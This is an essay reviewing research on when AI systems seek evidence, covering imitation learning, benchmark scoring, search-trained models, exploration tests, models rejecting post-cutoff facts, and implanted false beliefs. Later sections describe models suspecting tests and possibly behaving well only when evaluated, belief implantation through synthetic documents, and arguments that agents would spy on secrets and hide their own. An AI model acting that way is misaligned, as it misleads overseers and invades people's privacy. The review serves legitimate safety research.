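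The delusion is negligible if the system's observations reveal what the expert knew. It can be large when the observations are ambiguous and the system can't collect more data, which is also when it most needs to stay uncertain.

More demonstrations do not solve this problem either. Once the model makes a choice the recorded expert did not make, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's choice may come from a game with the prize in a different place. Ortega and colleagues' remedy needs an expert who stays available during training and, after each of the model's moves, says what they would do next. Standard reinforcement learning also avoids the mistake, because it treats an action as the agent's choice and learns from what follows.

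### What a score pays for

Whether a model goes beyond imitation to seek evidence may depend partly on how its answers are scored. Kalai and colleagues trace models' guessing to right-or-wrong scoring, and prove that under such scoring "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Such grading also gives no credit for asking what the user meant, so a model that asked whether the car was already at the car wash would score the same as one that gave the wrong answer.

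Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about some fact. Looking the fact up would raise that chance to 90% but deduct 0.1 points. The second column of scores deducts one point for an error.

| What the model does | Right-or-wrong scoring | One point off for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Looks it up and answers | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Looking up the answer scores highest under both rules, so the model has reason to look even without a penalty for errors. With right-or-wrong scoring, it should look whenever it is less than 80% likely to know the answer. The penalty raises that threshold only to 85%. If the model has no way to look things up, as in many tests, the last row no longer applies, and the model does best by guessing under the first rule and admitting ignorance under the second.

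The penalty for errors matters more when the deduction for looking is large. If a lookup took 0.7 off the score, it would be worth 0.2 under right-or-wrong scoring, less than a guess. With one point off for each error, it would be worth 0.1, more than either alternative.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A threshold of 50% gives the one-point penalty in the table. At 90%, an error loses nine points, and even the lookup scores −0.1. The model should then say "I don't know" unless it can find better evidence, such as a second independent source. Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still favors a guess over "I don't know".

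Stating the threshold is not enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Rewarding systems that can search

Reinforcement learning can produce the habit of looking things up, which imitation leaves out, because it rewards what works. It also has an advantage over the calculating agent with its mistaken 99% confidence, since training can favour lookups even when the model is confident, if they earn more reward than guesses.

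But the system has to try looking before training can reinforce it. In a common method, the system makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If no attempt in a group at the doors game includes a look and the prize is on the left, training reinforces opening the left door. In another game the prize is on the right, and training reinforces opening the right door, so the system goes on guessing. If one attempt includes a look, it earns 95, which is less than the 100 for a lucky guess. Looking scores higher than guessing only on average, over many games.

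So the behaviour a system learns by imitation matters a lot. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning for language-model agents mostly refines behaviour that the original model already supports. Weihs and colleagues point out that in Poisoned Doors, starting from imitation is worse than starting from scratch, because the agent first has to unlearn opening the unlocked doors and then find the code by chance.

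Current models look things up often enough for training to act on this behavior, and the effect can be large. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a model that could query a search engine and rewarded it only for correct final answers. By step 50, it searched before answering almost every question. It also learned to keep searching after it had found enough evidence, and by the end of training these extra searches made up about half the total.

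One would expect this behaviour when developers set no penalty for searching. An unnecessary search does not lower the score, so training does not discourage it. The model therefore learned to value information without accounting for the time and money users would spend on searches.

The obvious correction is to penalize each search, but this can easily go wrong. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty, searches fell sharply, accuracy dropped and training collapsed around step 250. *AdaSearch* (2025) reports the same tendency, with models avoiding searches even when they did not know the answer. The doors game suggests one way this can happen. If a system is still bad at using what it sees, it might open the right door only 52% of the time after looking. Looking then earns 52 − 5 = 47, less than guessing, so training discourages looking before the system has learned to benefit from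 it.

Tang and colleagues therefore did not penalise searches until accuracy stopped improving. They then had the model attempt each question with and without the search engine. They penalised any search on questions it could answer without searching. On the other questions, they penalised only searches beyond the smallest number that had led to a correct answer. The comparison has to be repeated during training, because the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

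On seven sets of factual questions, a model with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) answered 29.1% correctly without searching. After this training, it answered 48.7% correctly with an average of 0.97 searches per question. A rival method answered 49.8% correctly but used more than twice as many searches, averaging 2.19 per question. AdaSearch, which also trains the decision to search separately from the use of search results, made 34–38% fewer unnecessary searches than an earlier method called Search-R1.

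Training does not always make models search more. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions about images. After training, the model answered substantially more questions correctly without searching and reserved the search tool for unfamiliar subjects. The two projects used different questions, models and rewards, any of which might explain the different results. How much a model searches depends heavily on the details of its training, so knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning with a search tool is not enough to predict it.

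These results also cover only one kind of looking. A model that has learned to query a search engine for facts has learned to read more human text, but it may still not run a test or ask its user a question.

### Exploring an unfamiliar place

Interactive tasks come closer to direct evidence, because the agent has to act to find out what is there. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested agents in three text-based simulated worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game with hidden recipes. They listed what a competent explorer should discover in each, such as rooms, objects and what the objects can do. They then gave agents up to 100 steps with no task except to explore, and measured what fraction of the list each agent found.

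Agents trained only to complete tasks explored poorly. They stopped early or kept returning to a few familiar places, even though they were told to gather as much information as they could. When given a task, they tended to act on what they had learned in training before finding out how their current environment worked.

The researchers then alternated between rewarding the agent for completing a task and rewarding it for the share of the list it discovered. This improved both exploration and later performance on tasks, where the agent first explored, wrote a summary of what it had found and then used the summary. The exploration reward treats discovery as a final goal, but it avoids the noisy TV problem because each item on the list counts only once, and an endless supply of random pictures would earn nothing. However, the reward requires an advance list of what there is to find, which the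 designers of a simulated kitchen have but nobody has for the open world.

Older studies have also combined the two kinds of reward. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler, 2016) trained agents to identify things in pictures that they could uncover only a small patch at a time. The agents earned reward for the right answer and for every patch that improved their guess about the rest of the picture. They learned to search until they found, for example, a handwritten digit among clutter, and then to concentrate on it. When given a summary of the whole picture at the start, the agents went to the right place with little or no search.

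Results in truly unfamiliar settings are less encouraging. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained agents on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. During training, the success rate of the agent's single most likely attempt rose slightly, but the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed fell steadily. The agent had become a little better at its most likely approach while losing others that sometimes worked. Variety between attempts is different from gathering evidence within one, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning needs that variety to discover that gathering evidence helps.

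There is still little evidence that the habit of looking carries over to new settings. Ye and colleagues report improvements across their three worlds and in a harder variant of the household, but moving to that variant is a much smaller change than moving from a simulated household to a hospital or a factory.

### The case for learning from experience

Some researchers think the problem is building AI on human records at all. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that the next generation of systems should learn mostly from data they generate by acting in the world. They say human data is running out as a source of improvement and can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet.

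Their argument about inherited mistakes is the most relevant to the search for evidence. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. A system that cannot do the same will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however well it reasons.

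Silver and Sutton also explain why language models explore so little. Earlier reinforcement learning systems had to discover everything for themselves. Starting from human text made later systems much broader and reduced the need for exploration, but those systems lost some of the ability to discover their own knowledge.

They propose agents that keep learning over months or years and get their rewards from measured consequences. At present, a person often judges a model's advice before anyone has tried it. A health assistant could instead earn reward from changes in its user's resting heart rate and sleep. The user would choose the broad goal, and the user's satisfaction would adjust which measurements count. The agent could not earn this reward merely by sounding right. The reward would also let the agent take steps that bring no immediate benefit, which gathering information usually requires.

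Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and produced a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows how much a system can learn from experience when feedback is fast, exact and easy to get. Medicine has no equivalent of a proof checker, and a drug trial can take years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this delay but see a safety benefit in it, because it may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

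They think such agents could also notice when people are unhappy with their behaviour and change it. But they concede that agents acting for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which no longer think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

The proposal is an argument, with examples, about where AI should go, and it does not test whether experience makes systems look before they act. A system can learn from millions of trials during training and still, when someone uses it, act on what it learned without checking whether things have changed. Training has to include many situations in which an agent that checks earns more reward than one that doesn't for the system to develop a habit of checking.

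### Whether reasoning could supply the habit

One commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* thinks agents learn curiosity only where it raises their reward. If so, such training is needed. The commenter thinks curiosity raises reward only when the world is unpredictable, but not so unpredictable that nothing can be learned. The agent also has to remember what it finds, be able to use it, and last long enough to make up for the effort of looking.

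Developers can also explore on the system's behalf. A company with many copies of a robot could have each copy act on a different theory about the world without revising it, then train the next version on the results. The company would gather plenty of evidence even though no robot looked for any.

However, the post suggests that a system that can work out when evidence is worth having could decide to look even if nothing in its training rewarded looking in that situation. Similarly, anyone can solve the doors game when they first hear it, without having played.

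The results from Ye and colleagues favour the first view for the systems they trained. Those models could presumably have explained why exploring an unfamiliar house is useful, yet they explored one badly when asked to. But they had only four to eight billion parameters, and the strongest current models reason far better, so the reasoning view may still hold for the strongest models.

Better reasoning does little to help a system that is already certain of a wrong answer, such as one that has mistaken its own guess for an expert's. Training also shapes how a system reasons. A model rewarded for answering quickly may never check what information it lacks.

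The two views may be closer than they appear, because training can reward a general skill as well as a particular action. The same commenter describes robots that learned to move in simulations where the physics changed every time. No single set of movements worked everywhere, so the robots had to learn to work out within moments how their bodies behaved. They could then do the same in the real world, whose physics was one more variation. A model that had to find out something different in each training task might likewise learn to find things out in general.

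The views differ on what a system will do when looking would help but never earned reward during training. If the system can only learn to look through reward, it will act on what it already believes, but if it can reason that looking would help, it will stop and check. Until someone has shown that a given system will check without having been rewarded for it, a developer who needs it to check has more reason to train it on varied tasks that reward checking than to expect it to work this out for itself.

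## Testing whether current models seek evidence

To find out whether a system will check things without having been rewarded for it, a developer has to test it on a task for which someone can calculate how many checks it should make. The developer can then compare that number with how often the system looks things up. The second number isn't enough by itself, because a system that searches before every answer wastes time on questions it can already answer, and one that never searches may be right not to if searches take a lot of time or compute.

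### A task with a known right amount of checking

The purchasing system's problem is a good test of whether models seek evidence. A tester asks a language model to order part A or part B for a machine. As before, ordering the right part earns 100, ordering the wrong one loses 200, and ordering nothing earns 0. A record of past repairs shows the model what share of similar machines needed part A. For a fee, a technician will open the machine and report with certainty which part fits.

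The tester can now change three things separately. Changing the repair record changes how uncertain the model should be, and changing the fee changes the price of evidence. The tester can also make the evidence irrelevant by having the technician report the colour of the casing, which is unrelated to the part.

| Share of past machines that needed A | Inspection is worth | Fee of 10 | Fee of 40 | Fee of 80 |
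|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | inspect | inspect | inspect |
| 80% | 60 | inspect | inspect | order A |
| 95% | 15 | inspect | order A | order A |
| 99% | 3 | order A | order A | order A |

At 80%, for example, ordering A immediately is worth 40, and ordering after an inspection is worth 100 minus the fee. The model should therefore pay for an inspection if the fee is below 60, but it should never pay to learn the colour.

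The tester runs each combination many times and records how often the model buys the inspection. Missed and wasted checks should be counted separately, because they could cancel out in an average and they lose different numbers of points. With a fee of 10, a model that skips the inspection when the record stands at 50% gives up 90 points, while one that buys it at 99% gives up only 7.

The model can work out how uncertain to be from a repair record. Gaps in training data are harder to test because the model has no similar record of how reliable its knowledge is. To test these, the tester can use factual questions instead of the repair record and a search engine instead of the technician. The tester first turns the search engine off and asks a large group of similar questions, such as questions about events in a particular month. The model's accuracy on that group determines how useful a search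 would be. The tester then turns the search engine on and counts how often the model searches.

The tester uses separate runs to ask the model how confident it is, because asking during the main test might prompt it to check. Suppose the model answers without searching and is right 60% of the time. If it reports 99% confidence, its decision not to search is sensible given that estimate, but it needs better calibration. If it reports 60%, it recognized its uncertainty but didn't act on it.

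### Habit, obedience and stalling

A model might buy the right inspections just out of habit, if training has made checking its usual next step. Such a model will inspect whatever the fee, and will probably buy the colour report too. The tester can also move the same payoffs to an unfamiliar setting, such as choosing between two wedding venues. If the model stops checking there, it had learned a routine specific to machines.

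The model may also request inspections because it is obeying the prompt. Even mentioning a technician is a hint, since people seldom bring up useless services. The tester should compare a neutral prompt with one that recommends care and one that asks for speed, keeping the payoffs the same. If the number of inspections depends more on the wording than on the value of inspecting, the model is mostly obeying the prompt. A harder version of the test lists the technician only among the model's tools, so the model has to find the service itself.

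A stalling model can look diligent because it makes many checks, but it delays its decision or ignores the information it collects. To detect this, the technician should sometimes contradict the repair record, so that the tester can see whether the model's order follows the technician's report. Once a report settles the matter, the technician should offer a second inspection at the same price, which the model should decline.

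### Choosing between unknown payoffs

Published experiments cover parts of this design. The oldest use a puzzle called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player faces several buttons, each with a fixed but unknown chance of paying out, and learns about a button only by pressing it. Testing another button means giving up whatever the player could have won from the one that looks best. Standard algorithms play this game nearly as well as possible, so researchers can compare a model's play with theirs.

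*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on a game with five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 presses each with the plainest prompt. In more than 60% of those games, it pressed the best button only a handful of times and then never again. A simple program that always presses the button with the best average payout so far fails in the same way. With some other combinations of model and prompt, the model pressed every button about equally often to the end and so never used what it had learned.

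The researchers also varied the prompt, including a neutral version and one that hinted at the need to explore. The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with the hint, an instruction to reason step by step, and a running summary of each button's results, computed by other software. Without the summary, this combination failed. GPT-4 could therefore explore when someone advised it to and kept its records for it, which is closer to following instructions than to seeking evidence on its own initiative.

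In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the two larger ones 6.5, with almost no new ones after the first ten presses. When the models had to choose without writing out their reasoning, they tried only 2.5. When one button appeared repeatedly in the history they were given, the smallest model picked that button 96% of the time, regardless of its past rewards, while the largest did so 14% of the time.

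In the same experiments, knowing that exploration was useful did not reliably lead the models to explore. Their written reasoning about how to play was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct, they still pressed the button that had done best so far 64% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the game made them explore more, though still less than they should have.

Both results come from old or small models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the largest Gemma 2 model has 27 billion parameters.

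### Asking for what is missing

Asking someone is often the easiest way to get evidence. *QuestBench* (2025) gives models reasoning problems that lack a fact and scores whether they pick the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview was right 98% and 91% of the time on two sets of maths problems, but 50% of the time on logic puzzles and 42% on planning problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 8% of the time on the planning problems, or 34% when told to reason step by step. The maths problems may be easier because they contain few quantities, so a missing one stands out.

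These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The benchmark makes their task easier by requiring them to name a question, so they don't have to notice that they need one. When Sadi and colleagues removed the subject from factual questions without telling the models, the models asked for the missing subject or declined to answer only about a third of the time.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) came closer to the full test in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, because they could calculate what each question was worth. In their adaptation of the board game Battleship, a "captain" tries to sink ships hidden on a 64-square grid. On each turn, the captain either fires at a square or asks a "spotter", who can see the whole board, a yes-or-no question. A game allows 15 questions and 40 shots. The researchers recorded 126 games between people and then had language models play captain on the same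 boards.

They valued each question by its expected information gain, the amount of uncertainty about the board that the answer should remove. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Let *p* be the probability that the true answer is yes, *ε* the probability that the spotter gets it wrong, and H(x) the uncertainty about an event with probability x. Then:

gain = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

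The first term is the captain's uncertainty about what the spotter will say. The second is the part of that uncertainty caused by the spotter's mistakes, which carry no information about the ships. If the spotter errs 10% of the time, a question is worth at most 0.53 bits, when the true answer is equally likely to be yes or no. It is worth 0.21 bits when the true answer has a 90% chance of being yes, and nothing when the captain already knows the answer.

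To decide whether to ask, their ideal captain compares its best chance of a hit now with the best chance it expects to have after asking. It multiplies the second figure by 0.95, because a hit now is slightly better than a hit later, and asks if the result is still higher than the first.

GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later, as people did. Two weaker models, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-4-Scout, asked 14 or 15 on average, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all of its questions at the start. Llama-4-Scout could not have learned anything new from 18.5% of its questions, nor GPT-4o from 14.6% of its own. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions.

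The weaker models therefore asked the most questions and hit the fewest ships. Among people, however, pairs that asked more questions played better. Llama-4-Scout asked more questions than GPT-5, so judging curiosity by the number of questions would have rated it the more curious model.

When software chose the most informative of several candidate questions, the weaker models' accuracy rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When software also calculated the best shots from the answers and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and it beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched games at about 1% of the cost. The weaker models seem to have struggled mostly with using the answers. GPT-5 did not improve significantly with help on its questions or its shots, and Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already do something similar internally.

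The software worked because it could generate boards that fitted everything the captain had seen so far. Few real questions have possible answers that can be generated this way. The captains also knew from the rules that they could ask questions and that the ships were hidden.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, also hides the rules. Its games are played on a 64-by-64 grid and come with no instructions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that players have to explore to discover how each game works and what its goal is. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, while the organisers keep 55 for their own evaluations and another 55 for a competition.

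*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) distinguishes two uses of an action, exploring to learn the game and carrying out a plan to win it, and its scoring counts both. If *h* is the number of actions a first-time human player needs on a level and *a* is the number the agent needs, the score for a game is:

score = Σ level number × min(1.15, (h/a)²) ÷ Σ level number

The upper sum covers the levels the agent completes and the lower sum covers all levels, and later levels count for more. A separate cap keeps efficient play on some levels from making up for levels the agent never finished. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets only a quarter of the credit, so trying everything is a poor strategy. An earlier preview used the number of actions only to break ties, and *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that an agent could take up to 96,000 steps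 in a single game.

The leading models available when the benchmark launched in March 2026 scored below 1%. The score depends on how many actions an agent takes as well as how many levels it finishes. An agent could score 64% by finishing every level with 25% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching people in some games and failing in others. Either way, it would have to learn the rules of many unfamiliar games from its own actions without wasting too many of them.

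However, a model that explores well can still score low. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids, keeping the logic as close as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The text versions were not exact copies, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. Still, the result suggests that much of the difficulty of the originals lies in seeing the grid and reasoning about space, so a model could raise its score by improving at those without exploring any better. *DiG-bench* also runs games with and without the rules, which helps separate trouble finding the rules from trouble playing by them. A total count of actions cannot separate the two.

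The main difference outside games is that a system may not realise it has anything to find out. A player with no instructions will almost certainly notice that it doesn't know the rules. Llama already had an answer about blood lead, and nothing in the question indicated that the answer was out of date. Games also respond immediately, keep the same rules throughout and let the player experiment without hurting anyone. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can explore when it has no other way to proceed, but it is much weaker evidence that the system will check something it thinks it knows.

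### Searching too little and too much

Chatbots that can search the web are constantly in this second situation, because they have to decide which of their own answers to distrust. In January 2026, WIRED magazine asked four AI services why the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a few hours earlier. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply, which began "That didn't happen". Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, also got it wrong. Claude and Google's Gemini did not, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

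WIRED called the errors expected behaviour, given the models' cutoff dates. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees and attributes them to inconsistent decisions about when to search. ChatGPT had denied the event when it could have looked it up. When CJR's researchers asked it the same question two days after the capture, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. The question itself was also evidence of the event, since people rarely ask why something happened unless they have heard that it did.

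The language model may not have made that decision. Searches are slow and expensive, so the services use automatic routing to decide which questions get one. CJR says the companies do not disclose how this routing works. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and therefore used less computing power on the answer. Testing a finished product therefore measures the model and the routing together. To learn about the model itself, a tester has to give it a search tool directly and record when the model uses the tool.

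Tang and colleagues' model had the opposite fault, searching before it answered almost every question. Neither case shows that language models generally search too little or too much. We can tell which fault a given system has only by comparing its decisions to search with the value of each search, and it could search too little on some kinds of question and too much on others.

### Evidence that contradicts the training data

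Seeking evidence helps only if the system accepts what it finds. Gemini 3 rejected Karpathy's testimony about the year when it had no way to check it, and an older model, Gemini 2.5, rejected a clock reading. In April 2025 a user posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum. The model had noticed dates from 2025 and attributed them to a faulty clock on the user's machine. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

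Search did not fully solve the problem. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes tests of Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model searched without being told to and gave the right name. But in its visible reasoning, it described the search results as signs of "alternate reality or satire" because they carried dates from 2026. Asked about the vice president, it decided that the results were "almost certainly simulated" but answered as if they were true. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports similar reasoning when the model edited a newsletter about real events in AI and chose to treat them as fiction.

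According to the February post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer. The evidence changed its answers to the user, but it still treated 2026 as hypothetical in its reasoning. This resembles the mismatch that van Adrichem and colleagues found between the year models state and the tense they use. The user reports are few and cover only one family of models, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces an answer.

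A commenter on the post wonders whether this is a side effect of training models to resist attackers, who often try to control a model by making it believe strange things about its situation. If so, this training makes models harder to fool with false pages but slower to accept surprising true ones, and many true pages will be surprising long enough after a model's training cutoff.

Some models also consider whether their whole situation is a test. This suspicion has some basis, since developers and researchers put models through many invented scenarios. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) points out the problem for evaluators: a model that recognises a test might behave well during it and badly afterwards. Suspicion could distort a test of evidence-seeking in either direction. A model that thinks the search results are fake has less reason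 to rely on them, while one that expects to be graded on diligence may check more than it normally would. Testers can guard against this by using ordinary-looking tasks and comparing the results with what the model does for real users.

### Implanted falsehoods

Researchers can also deliberately create a conflict between belief and evidence. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents written as if some false claim were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Others ranged from plausible news to a false law of gravity.

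The model used most of these claims as it would use real knowledge, for instance when writing code for a smart oven. It mostly kept them even when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. It also kept them through four rounds of debate, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) interprets these results as a warning that researchers can't assume a model has adopted an implanted belief.

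When Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, question its own knowledge at increasing length before answering, its belief in the false claims barely changed. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In some runs it recalled that recipes commonly recommend 350°F and still settled on 450°F. The researchers suspect that training in reasoning gives models no incentive to criticise deeply held beliefs. A model that relies on memory alone may also have only other memories to weigh against a false belief, so outside evidence matters.

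Outside evidence did sharply reduce belief in the false claims. The researchers wrote the beginning of a reply in which the model searched the web and found a detailed account of the truth. But when the search returned the false account to a model without the special training, that model tended to accept it. Both findings suggest that models defer to authoritative-looking search results, which is useful only when those results are true.

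This experiment can't show whether a model would have searched, because the researchers wrote the search into its reply. One of their printed examples gives a hint. They had implanted the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence, then asked the model to fix a trading program. The task listed several tools, including a database of academic research. The model planned to use the other tools, but it cited the invented research from memory and didn't propose looking it up. It also planned to test the new program on past market data, which might have exposed the mistake. This is only one example, and the researchers did not count such cases.

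A later paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), used the same kind of training to implant beliefs about which behaviour authorities reward. The researchers scanned all of the model's responses for signs that it doubted these beliefs, since without doubt it would have no reason to check them, and found no clear instance.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to get the same effect from a sentence in the prompt. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked place before each document. They then put new false facts in that place and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 86% after training on ten thousand facts. Pushing back changed these beliefs more easily than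 beliefs implanted one at a time through documents.

The original model often went along with the facts in its prompt, but it scored only 9% because it almost always said where they had come from. Sutradhar and Roger counted that as a failure because they wanted the model to present the facts as its own knowledge. Naming the source is still useful in a system that should check its information, because a model that recognizes that a claim came from its prompt can check whether the prompt is reliable. In one printed answer, the trained model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated.

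None of these results shows how often a model with a false belief would look it up unprompted. Implanted facts would suit that test well, because researchers know what the model believes and that it is wrong, so they can calculate the value of a search. They could give the model that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F a working recipe search, vary how much a ruined cake would matter, and count how often the model searches before setting the oven.

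## Judging the harm an AI could do while gathering evidence

To judge what harm a system's search for evidence could do, it helps to work out which facts it would gain from knowing, and then how it could get them. Looking up a recipe before setting the oven harms nobody, but another system might gain just as much from reading a stranger's medical file.

### Predicting what a system would want to observe

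In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use a causal influence diagram to identify the useful facts. One point in the diagram stands for the system's decision, another for its utility, and the rest for facts about the world. An arrow between two facts means that one influences the other, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means that the system knows the fact when it decides.

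Their example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In words, the diagram looks like this:

race → high school → quality of education → university grade → accuracy ← predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The model takes each applicant's high school and gender as input, so an arrow also runs from each to the predicted grade. Gender has no other arrows because the example assumes it doesn't affect grades.

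To test whether a fact has value of information, you add an arrow from it to the decision and look for an open path from the fact to the utility that does not pass through the decision. The path can follow arrows in either direction, and information the system already has can close it. In this example, race affects grades only through the high school, so race adds no information about grades if the model already has the high school as an input.

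The rule reverses where two arrows point to the same fact. A path through that fact opens only if the system knows the fact or something that results from it. For example, a worn belt and a wrong part are unrelated, but either can stop a machine. Once a repair system knows that the machine has stopped, finding the belt intact makes a wrong part more likely.

Everitt and colleagues prove that knowing a fact with no open path is worthless to the system, however strong the influences that the arrows represent. If there is an open path, knowing the fact is valuable for at least some strengths of those influences. The test works only for facts that the decision can't influence.

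| Would the model gain from knowing this? | If it sees the high school | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | No |
| Race | No | Possibly |
| Quality of education | Possibly | Possibly |
| University grade | Possibly | Possibly |

Hiding one source of information from a model can give it an incentive to look for a more sensitive one. If the university hides the high school from the model to make it fairer, the model's predictions will no longer vary with race unless it learns an applicant's race some other way, which it now has an incentive to do.

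The same test works for the worker with lead in his blood. Suppose kidney disease would affect how he responds to treatment, and his medical file records whether he has it:

medical file ← kidney disease → health ← advice

A system that advises him could gain from reading the file, because the file can provide information about his health. If he tells the system about the disease himself, it no longer has a reason to read the file, at least for this purpose.

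The diagram does not show how useful a fact would be to the system, and the prediction depends on the diagram being accurate. A capable system may know of connections that its designers left out. The method also assumes that the agent makes the best possible decision, which many current models fail to do. And when it adds an arrow to show that the system has learned a fact, it leaves out everything the system would have to do to learn it.

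An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), distinguishes an observation incentive, which is a reason to learn a fact, from an intervention incentive, which is a reason to change it. A system can have both, just as a student who would gain from knowing how an exam is marked might gain more from changing the marks.

### Other people's secrets

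The arrows in such a diagram don't show whether anyone minds the system knowing something. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent will try to observe facts that other people want to keep secret. An agent learns how its environment works from what it observes, so better observations improve its predictions and let it achieve more utility. Someone else's wish to keep a fact secret doesn't make the fact less useful to the agent. Hibbard expects such agents to add cameras and other sensors for the same reason. If their goals conflict with other people's, he expects them to keep secrets of their own and to find out whether anyone has discovered those secrets.

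A weakness of the argument is that better predictions don't always increase utility, because evidence that couldn't change a decision is worth nothing. The university's model gains nothing from learning an applicant's gender, even if it is secret. The argument therefore applies more widely to systems with broader goals. Hibbard imagines a company whose AI talks to all its customers every day and is instructed to maximise profits. Almost any secret could affect some decision that system makes, whereas a system that orders spare parts has a reason to uncover very few.

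Hibbard does not think spying is inevitable. He objects to calling such behaviour a drive, because an agent will spy only if spying increases its expected utility. He points out that if people prefer a future in which AI agents don't spy, some utility function expresses that preference. This shows that a well-behaved agent is possible, but someone still has to build it. A system can know that people object to something without giving their objection any weight.

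### How a search does damage

A system can usually learn a fact in more than one way, and the harm depends largely on which way it picks. Suppose the worker's medical file is worth 5 points to the advice system, and asking his permission causes a delay that takes away 2. The system gains 5 points by opening the file without asking, and 3 by asking if he is sure to agree. If its designers deduct more than 2 points for opening the file without permission, it will ask. The deduction has to be larger if he might refuse. With an even chance of refusal, asking gains an average of only 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 points, so the deduction has to exceed 4.5.

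Experiments can change people, whereas intrusion only gives someone knowledge about them. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence later clicks. If the system doesn't know how someone would react to polarising posts, the most direct way to find out is to show them some. Past records are less informative, because the people who saw such posts before may have gone looking for them. But the experiment itself may make the user's opinions more extreme, and the user never agreed to take part. Hibbard noted in 2015 that social networks were already experimenting with users' emotions. The fear that a curious AI would experiment on humanity is the same concern on the largest scale.

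Observation also takes equipment, computing power and network capacity. A system has little reason to use these sparingly if someone else pays for them. Hibbard describes an extreme case, a chess machine that dismantles infrastructure to build itself more circuits. A far milder case occurred at OpenAI on 4 July 2026, when heavy traffic from AI agents caused an outage in a shared internal service.

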